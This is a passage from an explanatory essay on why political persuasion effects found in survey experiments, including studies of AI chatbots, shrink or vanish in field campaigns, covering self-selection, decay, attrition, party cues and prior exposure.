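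Study participants also select themselves. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, participants recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta ads. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. In their comparison of AI with expert humans, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they doubt that anyone could easily reproduce this outside a paid survey.

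To find out how much this matters, researchers need to know who would have chosen a message and who would have avoided it. Political scientists have developed experiments for this purpose, mostly to study partisan television. Participants first say what they would like to watch. The researchers then let some of them choose a programme and assign the others one at random. Among those assigned a programme, researchers can estimate its effect separately for people who wanted to watch it and people who did not.

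Without this information, a forecast can be wrong even if the formula is right. In the earlier invented population with three levels of interest in politics, the message reaches 50% of people in ordinary life and persuades 43% when everyone receives it. Multiplying these figures predicts that the message will persuade about 22% of the population in ordinary life, but it persuades only 12%, because the people who would seldom receive it are easier to persuade and raise the study's average.

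In the experiments behind Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson's 2013 book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, partisan talk shows had less effect on participants' opinions when participants could switch to entertainment, as they can at home. When they had to watch the political programmes, people who said they preferred entertainment reacted more strongly than news enthusiasts. Forced exposure thus exaggerated the influence of partisan television partly because it included people who would not normally watch it.

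Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and three colleagues refined the design in a 2019 article, *Persuading the Enemy*. People don't always watch what they say they would, so the researchers used the free-choice group to check how well stated preferences matched real choices, and calculated how much any mismatch could distort the results. They found that partisan media could change the opinions of both regular viewers and people who would normally avoid it. The effect on the second group is real but seldom occurs outside the experiment, because those people usually watch something else.

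In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN at home for up to seven hours a week, and quizzed them to check that they were watching. The viewers learned things about current events that they had not heard on Fox News, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. When the payments ended, they largely went back to their old viewing habits.

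Even committed partisans learned from a channel they would never have chosen, watching at home over several weeks. For these people, the main obstacle to persuasion was exposure. But the experiment required far more exposure than a campaign could hope to achieve. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers generally accept that the effects of partisan media build up with repeated viewing, and a month of CNN involves far more repetition than one leaflet or conversation.

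### When voters start the conversation

Campaigns have trouble getting people to talk to their chatbots, but some voters take political questions to a chatbot without being asked. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his 2026 ballot with ChatGPT.

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about elections differ widely. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) surveyed 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026 and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections (11% of those under 50 and 4% of those 50 and older). Of these users, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71% were checking things they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions on how to vote.

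A study by the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic organization, produced much higher figures. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* reports that 25% of Americans had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14% two weeks earlier. A rise of 11 points in two weeks is hard to believe, even though interest grows as an election approaches, and the study's questions differed from Pew's. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is still several times the share of people who answer a campaign's chatbot.

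Others see political answers from an AI without opening a chatbot. About 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to another Pew survey, reported in Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. These summaries reach people who don't want to talk to an AI, although a paragraph allows much less persuasion than a conversation.

Even with high exposure, these chatbots may not persuade people as much as those in the studies, which researchers had told to argue for one side. ChatGPT told the man in West Virginia that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, then compared the candidates on priorities he had set. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may instead reinforce the user's existing leaning. This would make voters more certain of their choice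 without changing it, and an experiment that measures persuasion as movement to the other side would miss it.

A popular chatbot that favoured one candidate could have a larger average effect than a texting campaign. Suppose it moved 5% of the people who used it for election information. With 8% of adults using it this way, the effect would be 0.4 points across all adults, more than four times the effect per person texted in the earlier example. Campaigns can't buy this exposure, because the companies that run the chatbots control it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for.

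Several of the voters in NPR's report used chatbots mainly for local races, because local newspapers had closed or shrunk. A chatbot may be one of a voter's few sources of information in these races, so its answers could matter more than in a presidential election.

### When voters do hear the message

Low exposure can explain why sending people a text or a newspaper has so little effect, but not why Working America's canvassers in late 2016 also failed to persuade voters who had answered the door and talked to them.

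Forced exposure doesn't guarantee a large effect either. In survey experiments, presidential ads barely changed anyone's vote, while ads about college tuition worked better, so exposure can't be the whole explanation.

People on a doorstep may pay less attention than people in a survey. A busy voter can nod along until the canvasser leaves, whereas a paid participant has set time aside and has to type replies. Professional canvassers can persuade people in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each, and had them argue for British policies by text. The canvassers moved participants by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale.

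The comparison with the American canvassers is loose. The British ones argued about policies rather than candidates and had longer conversations than most people would allow a stranger at the door. The researchers also asked for opinions as soon as the conversation ended.

But inattention probably doesn't explain the American results. Working America's canvassers persuaded voters in the Philadelphia primary, though they had no better way to hold people's attention at the door than they did in a general election.

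## The time between message and measurement

Controlled studies usually measure people's opinions within minutes of the message, while field experiments often measure them weeks later. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers spoke to voters between 21 September and 14 October, and a survey measured the effect around election day, 8 November. If most of an effect disappears within a month, a canvass and a message shown in an online survey could persuade people equally well at first but produce very different results.

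Delay can't account for every null result, though. In Florida and Missouri, the same organization surveyed voters soon after its autumn canvass, so any effect had hardly any time to fade. Kalla and Broockman estimate effects of about −2.5 and 1.5 percentage points there, neither distinguishable from zero.

If researchers find no effect some weeks after a message, the effect may have faded or may never have existed. They can tell which only if they also have an earlier measurement, and many field experiments don't have one. Kalla and Broockman's collection includes two estimates, of −1.0 and −2.6 points, for canvassing that took place more than two months before an election, with no immediate survey. These estimates are equally consistent with rapid decay and with canvassing that never worked.

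### Why effects fade

The simplest reason is that people forget arguments. But they can keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. Some political scientists think voters keep a running tally of how much they like a candidate, adjust it when they learn something, and then forget the details. A voter like this could forget a whole conversation and still rate the candidate lower because of it.

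Messages can also work by briefly making an issue more prominent. People who see an ad about crime may judge a candidate on crime if they are surveyed that evening. A week later, they are thinking about prices or schools and give the answer they would have given before the ad, even though they haven't forgotten what it said.

Later messages can also remove an effect, even when they reach the treatment and control groups equally. Suppose voters learn from a mailer in July that their representative voted to close a hospital, and their support for the challenger rises to 44%, compared with 40% in the control group. By November everyone has learned about the vote from the news, and support is 44% in both groups. The effect is now zero, although nobody who received the mailer has changed their mind back. The mailer only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

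Kalla and Broockman emphasize prominence and later messages. They argue that early contact persuades because the campaign hasn't started and voters hear little else about the race. The experiments don't test this directly, because they measure only the difference between the two groups, not what people remember or have heard since.

### Early and late messages compared

Kalla and Broockman found four cases, including two of their own, in which researchers measured the effect of an early message more than once. In three of these cases, researchers also tested a similar message close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

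| Message | Early message, measured early | Early message, measured late | Late message, measured late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television ads for Rick Perry (per 1,000 rating points) | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvass for the 2016 Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvass for a 2015 Washington state special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

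Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The Perry figures come from the television experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues, and the mailer figures from Kalla and Broockman's reanalysis of data from Doherty and Adler.

The delay before a "late" measurement varies widely. The second Perry measurement came within a week of the first, so only the Perry case shows the effect decaying within days. The other cases show only that the effect had disappeared by the time the election was near.

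The evidence for decay is weaker than it appears in the table. Kalla and Broockman selected cases with a clear early effect, and early effects that are large partly by luck tend to look smaller when researchers measure again, even if nobody has changed their mind. In Ohio, for example, a canvass in late May and early June had no detectable immediate effect on the Senate race, and the August canvass had none on the presidential race. The August effect on the Senate race was the largest of the three, so some of the 5.9 points was probably chance.

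Chance is unlikely to explain all of the declines, because all four estimates fell by about 4 to 6 points and the fall in the Perry experiment is too large to attribute to sampling error alone.

The third column suggests that campaigns can't solve the problem of decay just by waiting until the last few weeks. A late message has little time to fade, but it seems to have little immediate effect, which Kalla and Broockman attribute to party loyalty and to what voters have already heard. The evidence from Ohio is weaker because the late estimate there comes from a nonrandomized comparison.

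Effects may last longer when party labels don't help voters choose. A survey measured the 11-point effect of Working America's canvass in the Philadelphia primary a week after the canvass. About a month after that survey, in the last week of the campaign, the estimate was still 9 points. It was too imprecise to rule out zero, but it doesn't suggest the rapid decay found in the Perry experiment.

### Chatbot conversations a month later

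Some of the chatbot studies also surveyed people again later. In the US candidate experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one-third of the effect remained after a month, so the 2.9-point gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups would have shrunk to about 1 point, or about half a point for each chatbot.

Effects on policy opinions lasted slightly better. In the large British study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up people who had talked to GPT-4o in either of two rounds. After one month, 36% of the effect remained in one round and 42% in the other.

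Chen and colleagues measured attitudes again five weeks after their first experiment on immigration. Their main measure was the average of answers to three questions about college benefits for illegal immigrants, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, so 57% of it remained. The effect of the three-minute video fell from 0.349 to 0.196, leaving 56%, so the change didn't last longer after a conversation than after a video.

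Chen and colleagues also report that the rise of about 13 percentage points in support for lower tuition fees had shrunk to about 5 points after five weeks. Their appendix gives 15.5 and 6.9 points for that question. The figures of 13 and 5 are closer to the average of all three questions, which fell from 12.4 to 5.3. With either pair of figures, a little under half of the effect remained, a smaller share than on the index.

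The difference between 57% and a little under half may be chance, but it could also come from how the two measures count people. Suppose someone moves from 2 ("disagree") to 4 ("agree") after the conversation, then settles at 3 ("neither"). Half of that change remains in the index, but none of it remains in the percentage of supporters.

A chatbot's effect therefore shrinks to between a third and a little over half of its original size after about a month. This decline explains a substantial part of the gap between surveys and field experiments, but not all of it. A 13-point effect on opinion of a policy would still be 4 to 7 points after a month, far more than canvassers achieved in the last weeks of the 2016 election.

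Conversations with other aims have had mixed results. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about environmental policy made people feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded a week later.

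*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation encouraging people to recognize the limits of their knowledge had the same estimated effect after 14 days as immediately afterwards, but with 400 participants, the estimate is also compatible with a loss of about half the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that was slightly larger after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part, too few to show whether the effect was growing or shrinking.

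### Half-lives and the shape of decay

Researchers can compare follow-ups at different intervals by calculating a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. This assumes exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion of its remaining size every day:

half-life = days elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ share remaining)

If one-third of the effect remains after 30 days, the half-life is 30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 19 days. At that rate, a chatbot's 10-point effect would shrink to 5 points after 19 days and 2.5 points after 38.

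| Subject | Delay | Share remaining | Half-life if decay is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump | About 1 month | About one-third | 19 days |
| British policies, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 20 to 24 days |
| Immigration, tuition question | 5 weeks | 45% | 30 days |
| Immigration, index | 5 weeks | 57% | 43 days |
| British policies, newer models | 5 to 10 months | 14% | About 110 days |

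The last row comes from the comparison of AI with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the separate charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

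If the half-life were 24 days, an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to a few thousandths of a point after ten months. Either the newer models' effects were unusually durable from the start, or decay is fast at first and then slows. The second explanation seems more likely, because a constant half-life of 110 days would leave more than 80% of the effect after a month, and none of the one-month studies of political opinions found close to that much.

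Two measurements can't establish which curve a study's effect follows, because many curves pass through the same two points. The table below compares three possible curves, each with one-third of the effect remaining after 30 days.

| Pattern of decay | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant half-life of 19 days | 77% | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Decay that gradually slows | 51% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
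| Two-thirds fades with a half-life of 2 days, the rest is permanent | 39% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If a conversation takes place a week before an election, between 39% and 77% of its effect could remain when people vote. If it takes place three months before, the range is 4% to 33%. The pattern in which decay gradually slows comes closest to the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after about ten months, but this comparison is between different experiments with different AI models. To determine which pattern is right, researchers would need to survey the same people several times, for instance after a day, a week, a month and three months.

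Extra surveys can themselves change people's answers, because people are asked the same question repeatedly. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether a chatbot that helped people judge the accuracy of claims improved their judgement a week later. In the United States it seemed to, but only because the second survey included some claims that people had already seen. A control group removes most of this problem, as long as repetition affects both groups equally.

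For a campaign, the relevant delay is the time between the message and each person's vote, which may be well before election day. If someone talks to a chatbot and votes by post the next morning, the effect has almost no time to fade. Kalla and Broockman measured time to election day for everyone because they lacked consistent dates for early voting.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can have a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI turned each description into a short statement, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true. The AI then argued against the theory in a conversation tailored to that person's evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on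 average, and the researchers detected no fading of this effect two months later.

This is very different from the political studies, where more than half of the effect on candidate preference disappeared within a month. The subject matter may be part of the reason. A person who learns that a photograph was faked has lost a reason for their belief, and the change can last even if they forget the counterargument. Few people will have seen a detailed rebuttal of their own evidence before, while candidates' supporters and opponents keep repeating their arguments until election day.

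Another objection concerns how Costello and his colleagues measured belief. The statement people rated often included the evidence they had given. Someone who accepted that this evidence was wrong could therefore rate the statement lower while still believing in the conspiracy. The finding that the effect lasted two months doesn't answer this objection, because a concession about one piece of evidence could last just as long as a real loss of belief.

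*Just the Facts* (2026) repeats the original treatment, but some versions change when people rate their belief and others change how specific the AI's summary is. If belief falls as far when people rate a general statement of the theory as when they rate a specific one, a narrow concession can't explain the result. Another version tells people beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, and one replaces the conversation with a single message.

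### People who don't return

Between a sixth and a third of participants typically miss the follow-up survey. This makes the estimates less precise and can bias them if the message affects who comes back.

Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and a chatbot raises this to 50% for one day, after which everyone returns to their old opinion. A month later, the true effect is zero. In the control group, a quarter of people skip the follow-up survey whatever their opinion, so support is still 40% among those who answer. In the treatment group, the conversation annoyed some opponents of the policy, so 30% of opponents skip the survey compared with 20% of supporters. Support among those who answer is therefore 43%, and the chatbot appears to have a lasting effect of 3 points.

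The overall dropout rates in this example are 25% and 26%, so a researcher who compared only those rates would see no cause for concern. The bias could also go the other way if people who had changed their minds were less likely to return.

In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, 32% of the control group was missing, compared with 35% of the chatbot groups and 36% of the video group. The researchers compared returning participants on 14 characteristics recorded before the experiment, including age, ideology and opinions on immigration, and found no significant differences between the groups. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't show whether people who disliked the conversation were less likely to return than similar people who enjoyed it. Returning participants in all groups were also about two years older on average than the full sample, so the results may not apply to everyone who took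 part.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* had a higher return rate, 84%, which didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the British study with a one-month follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated both the immediate and the later effect using only people who had answered both surveys, so that the effect wouldn't seem to shrink just because the most persuadable people had dropped out. This method doesn't correct for different kinds of people leaving the treatment and control groups.

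The ten-month follow-up had the most thorough checks on dropout. About 69% of participants returned, at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. Hackenburg and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, and calculated how far uneven dropout could have shifted the results. The AI's lead over human persuaders held in both analyses. But by then the lead was only 1.5 points and the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, both smaller than the false effect that a modest difference in dropout produces in the example.

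## Party loyalty, rival messages and what people already know

Fading can't explain why canvassing had no detectable effect in Florida and Missouri. Kalla and Broockman argue that in the last weeks of a US general election, almost nothing a campaign tells voters will change their choice. By then voters have heard the arguments, can choose by party label, and have heard from both sides. Many controlled studies differ in all three respects, because they measure opinions about a policy, mention no party and present only one side.

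If this theory is right, the large effects in surveys are real but occur under different conditions. A chatbot could change many people's opinions on college tuition and still win almost no votes for a presidential candidate.

### The theory and its predictions

According to Kalla and Broockman, a campaign message can persuade voters either by giving them new information or by making something they already know more prominent when they decide.

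Campaigns have less new information to offer voters as the election approaches. By November, the news has exposed voters to most of what there is to know about the candidates, and they have remembered what they care about. Someone who has ignored a candidate's tax plan through weeks of coverage will probably ignore a leaflet about it too. The information voters do remember rarely favours the other party, because Americans' opinions on issues match their party loyalties much more closely than they used to. A Democrat who learns more about the Democratic candidate's positions will mostly find more to agree with. The obvious targets for persuasion are people who side with one party on some issues and the other on the rest, and there are fewer of them than before.

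Making an issue prominent works best when nobody is drawing attention to other issues. During a campaign, both parties and the news media constantly raise issues, so one more reminder about crime or schools adds little. Voters who choose mainly by party don't need the reminder to decide.

Kalla and Broockman derive six predictions from this argument. The table sets them beside the results of their meta-analysis.

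| Election | Timing of the message | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Last two months | None | Average near zero |
| General | Earlier | Positive, but fades before the election | 2.1 points at first, −0.6 later |
| Ballot measure | Late | Positive | Clearly positive |
| Ballot measure | Early | Positive, may fade | Not tested |
| Primary | Late | Positive | Positive but very imprecise |
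| Primary | Early | Positive, may fade | Not tested |

The evidence for early persuasion in general elections is mixed. The average effect is 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.5. Seven of the 11 estimates come from a single study of different kinds of advertising, and four of those seven are negative. Without that study, the average rises to 3.2 points and the interval excludes zero, but Kalla and Broockman have no independent reason to treat it as an exception.

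Ballot measures lack the party labels of general elections, but voters also usually know less about them, so the larger effects could come from unfamiliarity. Researchers have to test each part of the theory separately to find out which one explains these effects.

### Party labels

One of the North Carolina experiments in 2016 comes close to isolating the effect of party labels. After discussing the presidential and Senate races, Working America's canvassers encouraged voters to take leaflets about the governor's race, which had the usual party labels, and a state Supreme Court race, which was officially nonpartisan. Support for the endorsed candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the court race (standard error 0.08) and 0.07 in the governor's race (standard error 0.05). In evenly divided contests, these effects would be about 9 and 3.5 percentage points.

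The same canvassers gave out both leaflets at the same doors, so the audience can't explain the difference. Chance could explain it, because its standard error is about 0.09 if the two estimates are independent. Most people know less about judicial candidates than about a governor, so even here the effects of the label and of unfamiliarity are hard to separate. Kalla and Broockman add that some voters may have answered the survey with the leaflet in front of them.

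Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand varied party cues directly in a survey experiment in September 2021, which MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes. The participants were more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. The survey covered 24 policy issues, and each person rated their agreement on several of them from 1 to 7. Before each rating, they saw one of four things:

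- their party leader's position
- an argument against that position
- both the position and the argument
- neither

For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found that using methods such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. If loyalty made people dismiss the argument, the argument should have had less effect on those who saw Trump's position.

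In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's (2023) experiment, party leaders' positions influenced people, but the arguments changed opinions by about as much whether or not people had seen the leader's position. The pattern was similar across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the experiment and got the same results, which also held up under several additional checks. Their reanalysis makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether other people would respond in the same way.

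In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand concludes that partisans treat a party cue and an argument as separate pieces of evidence and combine them. This contradicts the idea that a party label makes other information irrelevant, at least for opinions on policy. However, the party cue in the survey gave only the leader's position, without the reasons and talking points that partisan media would supply. Some participants must also have known the leader's position already, so the groups that saw no cue weren't entirely free of its influence.

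Even if the finding holds for candidates, messages could still have very small effects on votes. Suppose a message multiplies everyone's odds of supporting a candidate by 1.25, however loyal they are to a party. (Odds are the chance of supporting the candidate divided by the chance of not doing so.)

| Type of voter | Chance of support before | Chance after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 55.6% | 5.6 |
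| Loyal to the other party | 5% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Loyal to the candidate's party | 95% | 96.0% | 1.0 |

If everyone is undecided, as might happen with an obscure ballot measure, the message gains 5.6 points. If 45% of voters are loyal to each party and 10% are undecided, it gains 1.5. Voters in the second electorate are just as willing to listen, but few are close to switching. Tappin and his colleagues' result is therefore compatible with near-zero effects in general elections, though for a different reason than Kalla and Broockman give. This explanation doesn't predict that early messages will work better than late ones, since most people are loyal to the same party in June as in November.

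*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. A chatbot that supplies facts about a policy might therefore make people rely less on their party's position, while one that only encouraged reflection would not. In a general election, more information may have less effect on partisans, because most of it points them towards the party they already support.

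### The messenger's party

Campaign messages often carry a party cue because voters can tell who sent them, while a chatbot that argues for a policy in a university survey is usually not linked to a party.

This difference mattered in a series of studies on COVID-19 messages that researchers ran with health authorities. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that endorsements from partisan figures often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement moved different groups in different directions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects on average and rarely divided people, even though the pandemic had become a partisan issue.

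*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* measured how the messenger's party affected responses to messages about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, a subject few people have firm views about. On a scale from 0 to 10, support was higher when the messenger belonged to the respondent's own party rather than the other party, by 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats. The effect on trust was about three times as large, at 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats.

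On a 100-point scale, the effect on support would be about 4 points, similar to the shift that Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot produced among Trump supporters. So if a party took a policy chatbot that had worked in a survey and put its own name on it, the chatbot could lose a good part of its effect on the other party's voters. The candidate chatbots would lose less of their effect, since they already argued openly for Harris or Trump.

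### What people have heard before

An experiment can find no effect because participants heard the message before the study began and it had already influenced them. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this earlier exposure, which they call "pretreatment", in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012). They controlled it themselves in one study, and it had occurred naturally in the other. In both studies, it could change the later experiment's results.

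Suppose an argument wins over 10% of people the first time they hear it and nobody after that. If 80% of the public has already heard it, it has gained 8 points in both the treatment and control groups before the study starts. The experiment can only persuade people in the remaining 20%, so it finds an effect of 2 points. That is the relevant figure for a campaign deciding whether to repeat the argument, but the argument's total effect is 10 points.

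This affects the comparison between field experiments and surveys because the two kinds of study tend to test different messages. A leaflet in October usually repeats what the candidate has been telling voters for months. A survey experiment on an obscure policy may be the first time participants have heard any argument about it. Kalla and Broockman cite work that fits this explanation. Leeper and Rune Slothuus found that new information about the substance of a choice could change people's attitudes, but that emphasizing particular aspects of the choice did little once people had that information.

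The Oregon mailer on abortion probably worked because it told voters something they didn't know about their senator. Kalla and Broockman offer a similar explanation for the late gains among the voters Working America targeted in Ohio in 2016. More than 60% of Hillary Clinton's television ads were solely about the candidates' personal characteristics, whereas the canvassers talked about the economy, so voters may have heard a less familiar case for Clinton. But the organization's August canvass had also focused on economic issues and had no detectable effect on the presidential race, so better targeting is at least as likely to explain the late gains.

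The great majority of voters in these competitive races received no other persuasive visit, so too many visits from canvassers can't be the problem. But voters could still have heard the canvassers' arguments on television or from friends.

### Messages from the other side

Most survey experiments present only one side of an argument. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2004 study by Druckman, which found that competing messages limit and often eliminate the effect of emphasizing one side. Someone who reads only that a rally threatens public safety may oppose it. If they also read about free speech, they are more likely to rely on their own values.

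In a campaign, opposing messages often arrive days or weeks apart. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and Druckman report two experiments in which people received competing messages over time. Most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the messages as they received them had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

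The order of messages matters a lot for field experiments. In the invented example below, candidates A and B each have a message that moves support by 4 points when voters hear nothing else. The table gives the percentage of voters who support A.

| What voters hear | If both messages count equally | If only the latest counts and B's comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 50 | 50 |
| A's message only | 54 | 54 |
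| B's message only | 46 | 46 |
| Both messages | 50 | 46 |

Suppose A's campaign sends its message to a random half of voters, and B's campaign answers with ads that everyone sees. The experiment then compares people who heard both messages with people who heard only B's. If the messages are equally persuasive, support for A might be 50 percent in the first group and 46 percent in the second. The two messages cancel out among voters who heard both, but A's experiment still measures the full 4-point effect of its message.

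If only the latest message counts, the experiment finds no effect, because B's ads have erased the difference between the groups. That result is correct, since A's message would have gained no votes by election day, even though it would have worked if B hadn't replied.

So opposing campaigning isn't enough on its own to explain a null result. Either the other side's messages have to overwrite the earlier ones, or voters must already have heard A's argument elsewhere. The results for ballot measures and primaries support this, since campaigns still seem to have persuaded voters even though nearly all of those contests were competitive.

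### Why surveys ask about policies

Field experiments in candidate elections depend on campaigns, partly because US universities may not legally intervene in those elections. Campaigns want votes, so researchers measure voters' choice between the candidates who are running.

Researchers who write their own messages have more freedom to study policies in any year, compare many of them, and choose ones on which there is something new to say. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* explains its choice of policies partly by their importance for elections, ballot initiatives and social movements. It included polarized issues, and the experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also covered controversial ones, so surveys don't simply avoid difficult subjects. But people can have strong feelings about immigration without ever having thought about what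 tuition fees illegal immigrants should pay.

Policy experiments are also cheaper, because larger effects take fewer participants to detect. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if detecting a one-point effect takes 39,000 people in each group, detecting a ten-point effect takes about 390. A researcher with a budget for 2,000 participants has good reason to pick a subject on which people's opinions change a lot.

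Effects on policy opinions are hard to translate into effects on votes. Kalla and Broockman note that opinions on issues seem to behave differently from candidate choices. If a chatbot persuades 20 people in 100 to support lower tuition fees, and one of those 20 cares enough about the subject to change their vote, a candidate who supports lower fees gains one vote. The 20-point effect on opinion becomes a one-point effect on votes, even if none of the persuasion fades.

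### Whether the chatbot results fit

The chatbot experiments by Lin and colleagues broadly follow the pattern the theory predicts. The gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots was about 3 points for US presidential candidates, 10 in Canada and Poland, and 23 for people without strong views on the Massachusetts ballot measure.

The US result is also less of an exception than it seems, because results from the two kinds of study don't clearly differ for US general elections. Half the gap on vote choice was between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points for each chatbot, which is within Kalla and Broockman's interval of −0.5 to 1.7 points for personal contact late in a general election. The chatbots should look better than canvassers in this comparison, though, because their participants had agreed to take part and voted only in a survey, minutes after the conversation.

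Party labels can't explain why the effect was three times as large in Canada and Poland, because voters there also knew which party backed each candidate. Looser party loyalties could be the reason, but the candidates were also less familiar than Trump, who was running for president for the third time in a row. Mark Carney became leader of Canada's Liberals only weeks before the 2025 election, and Karol Nawrocki, who won the Polish presidency, had never held elected office. The experiments also took place in different years and drew on different groups of participants, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

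The ballot measure had no party label, but it also concerned psychedelic drugs, which few people had discussed as much as they had discussed Trump. The 23-point gap leaves out people who began with strong views, whereas the candidate figures include everyone. Strong opponents of the measure still moved by 15 points compared with a control group, so the choice of participants doesn't explain the whole difference.

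Vargiu and Nai report that the US chatbots persuaded people more when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. This fits the theory less well, because if most voters already agree with their own party on the issues, policy arguments should be unlikely to persuade them.

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from the 59 survey experiments on presidential ads that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran in 2016. The theory predicts larger effects in primaries, where candidates share a party label and the general election is months away. But the ads had similarly small effects in the primaries and the general election, and on partisans and independents.

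Prior knowledge may explain the ads' small effects. Trump and Clinton were already famous in the spring of 2016, and a 30-second ad contains little that a regular news viewer hasn't heard. If so, the experiments would be a poor test of how well ads work for unknown candidates. The party label would also matter less than Kalla and Broockman suggest, because removing it did not make the ads noticeably more effective.

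### When both sides use persuasive AI

The gap between Lin and colleagues' groups applies to an electorate in which every voter hears from only one side. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside a study encounter many contrasting messages and can ignore any of them.

A campaign's own field experiment wouldn't measure the combined effect of both sides' chatbots. In the example with candidates A and B, if the messages count equally, each campaign finds a 4-point effect from its own chatbot whether or not the other has one. Each would be right to conclude that it would lose votes by giving up its chatbot, but when both use one, the result is 50-50, the same as if neither did.

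A difference in reach between the two sides may matter more than a difference in skill. Suppose each conversation moves vote choice by 5 percentage points, and side A's chatbot talks to 2% of voters while side B's talks to 1%. If the effects simply add up, A's net gain is 0.05 points.

To find out whether the two effects add up, researchers would need four groups of people, who talked to A's chatbot, B's, both or neither. They would also have to vary which chatbot came first and how long people waited before the second conversation, since the later one might have more influence. They would need to look at more than the average effect, because it would be zero if half the people who heard both sides moved 5 points towards A and the other half moved 5 points towards B, even though everyone had changed their opinion.

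## Answers shaped by the study itself

Party loyalty and familiar arguments can explain why a message works in a survey and fails in a campaign, but only if people in the survey changed their minds. Some may have given a different answer without doing so.

A participant who rates a policy at 30 out of 100, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then sees the same question again can probably guess what the researchers are studying. Someone who wants to be helpful, or who feels it would be rude to ignore the chatbot's arguments, might answer 35 without thinking any better of the policy. People in the control group have no such reason to raise their ratings, so random assignment doesn't remove this demand effect, and the extra 5 points count as persuasion. If the study compares two chatbots that argue for opposite sides, demand effects push the groups' ratings in opposite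 directions, and the measured difference includes both shifts.

### Experiments that reveal the hypothesis

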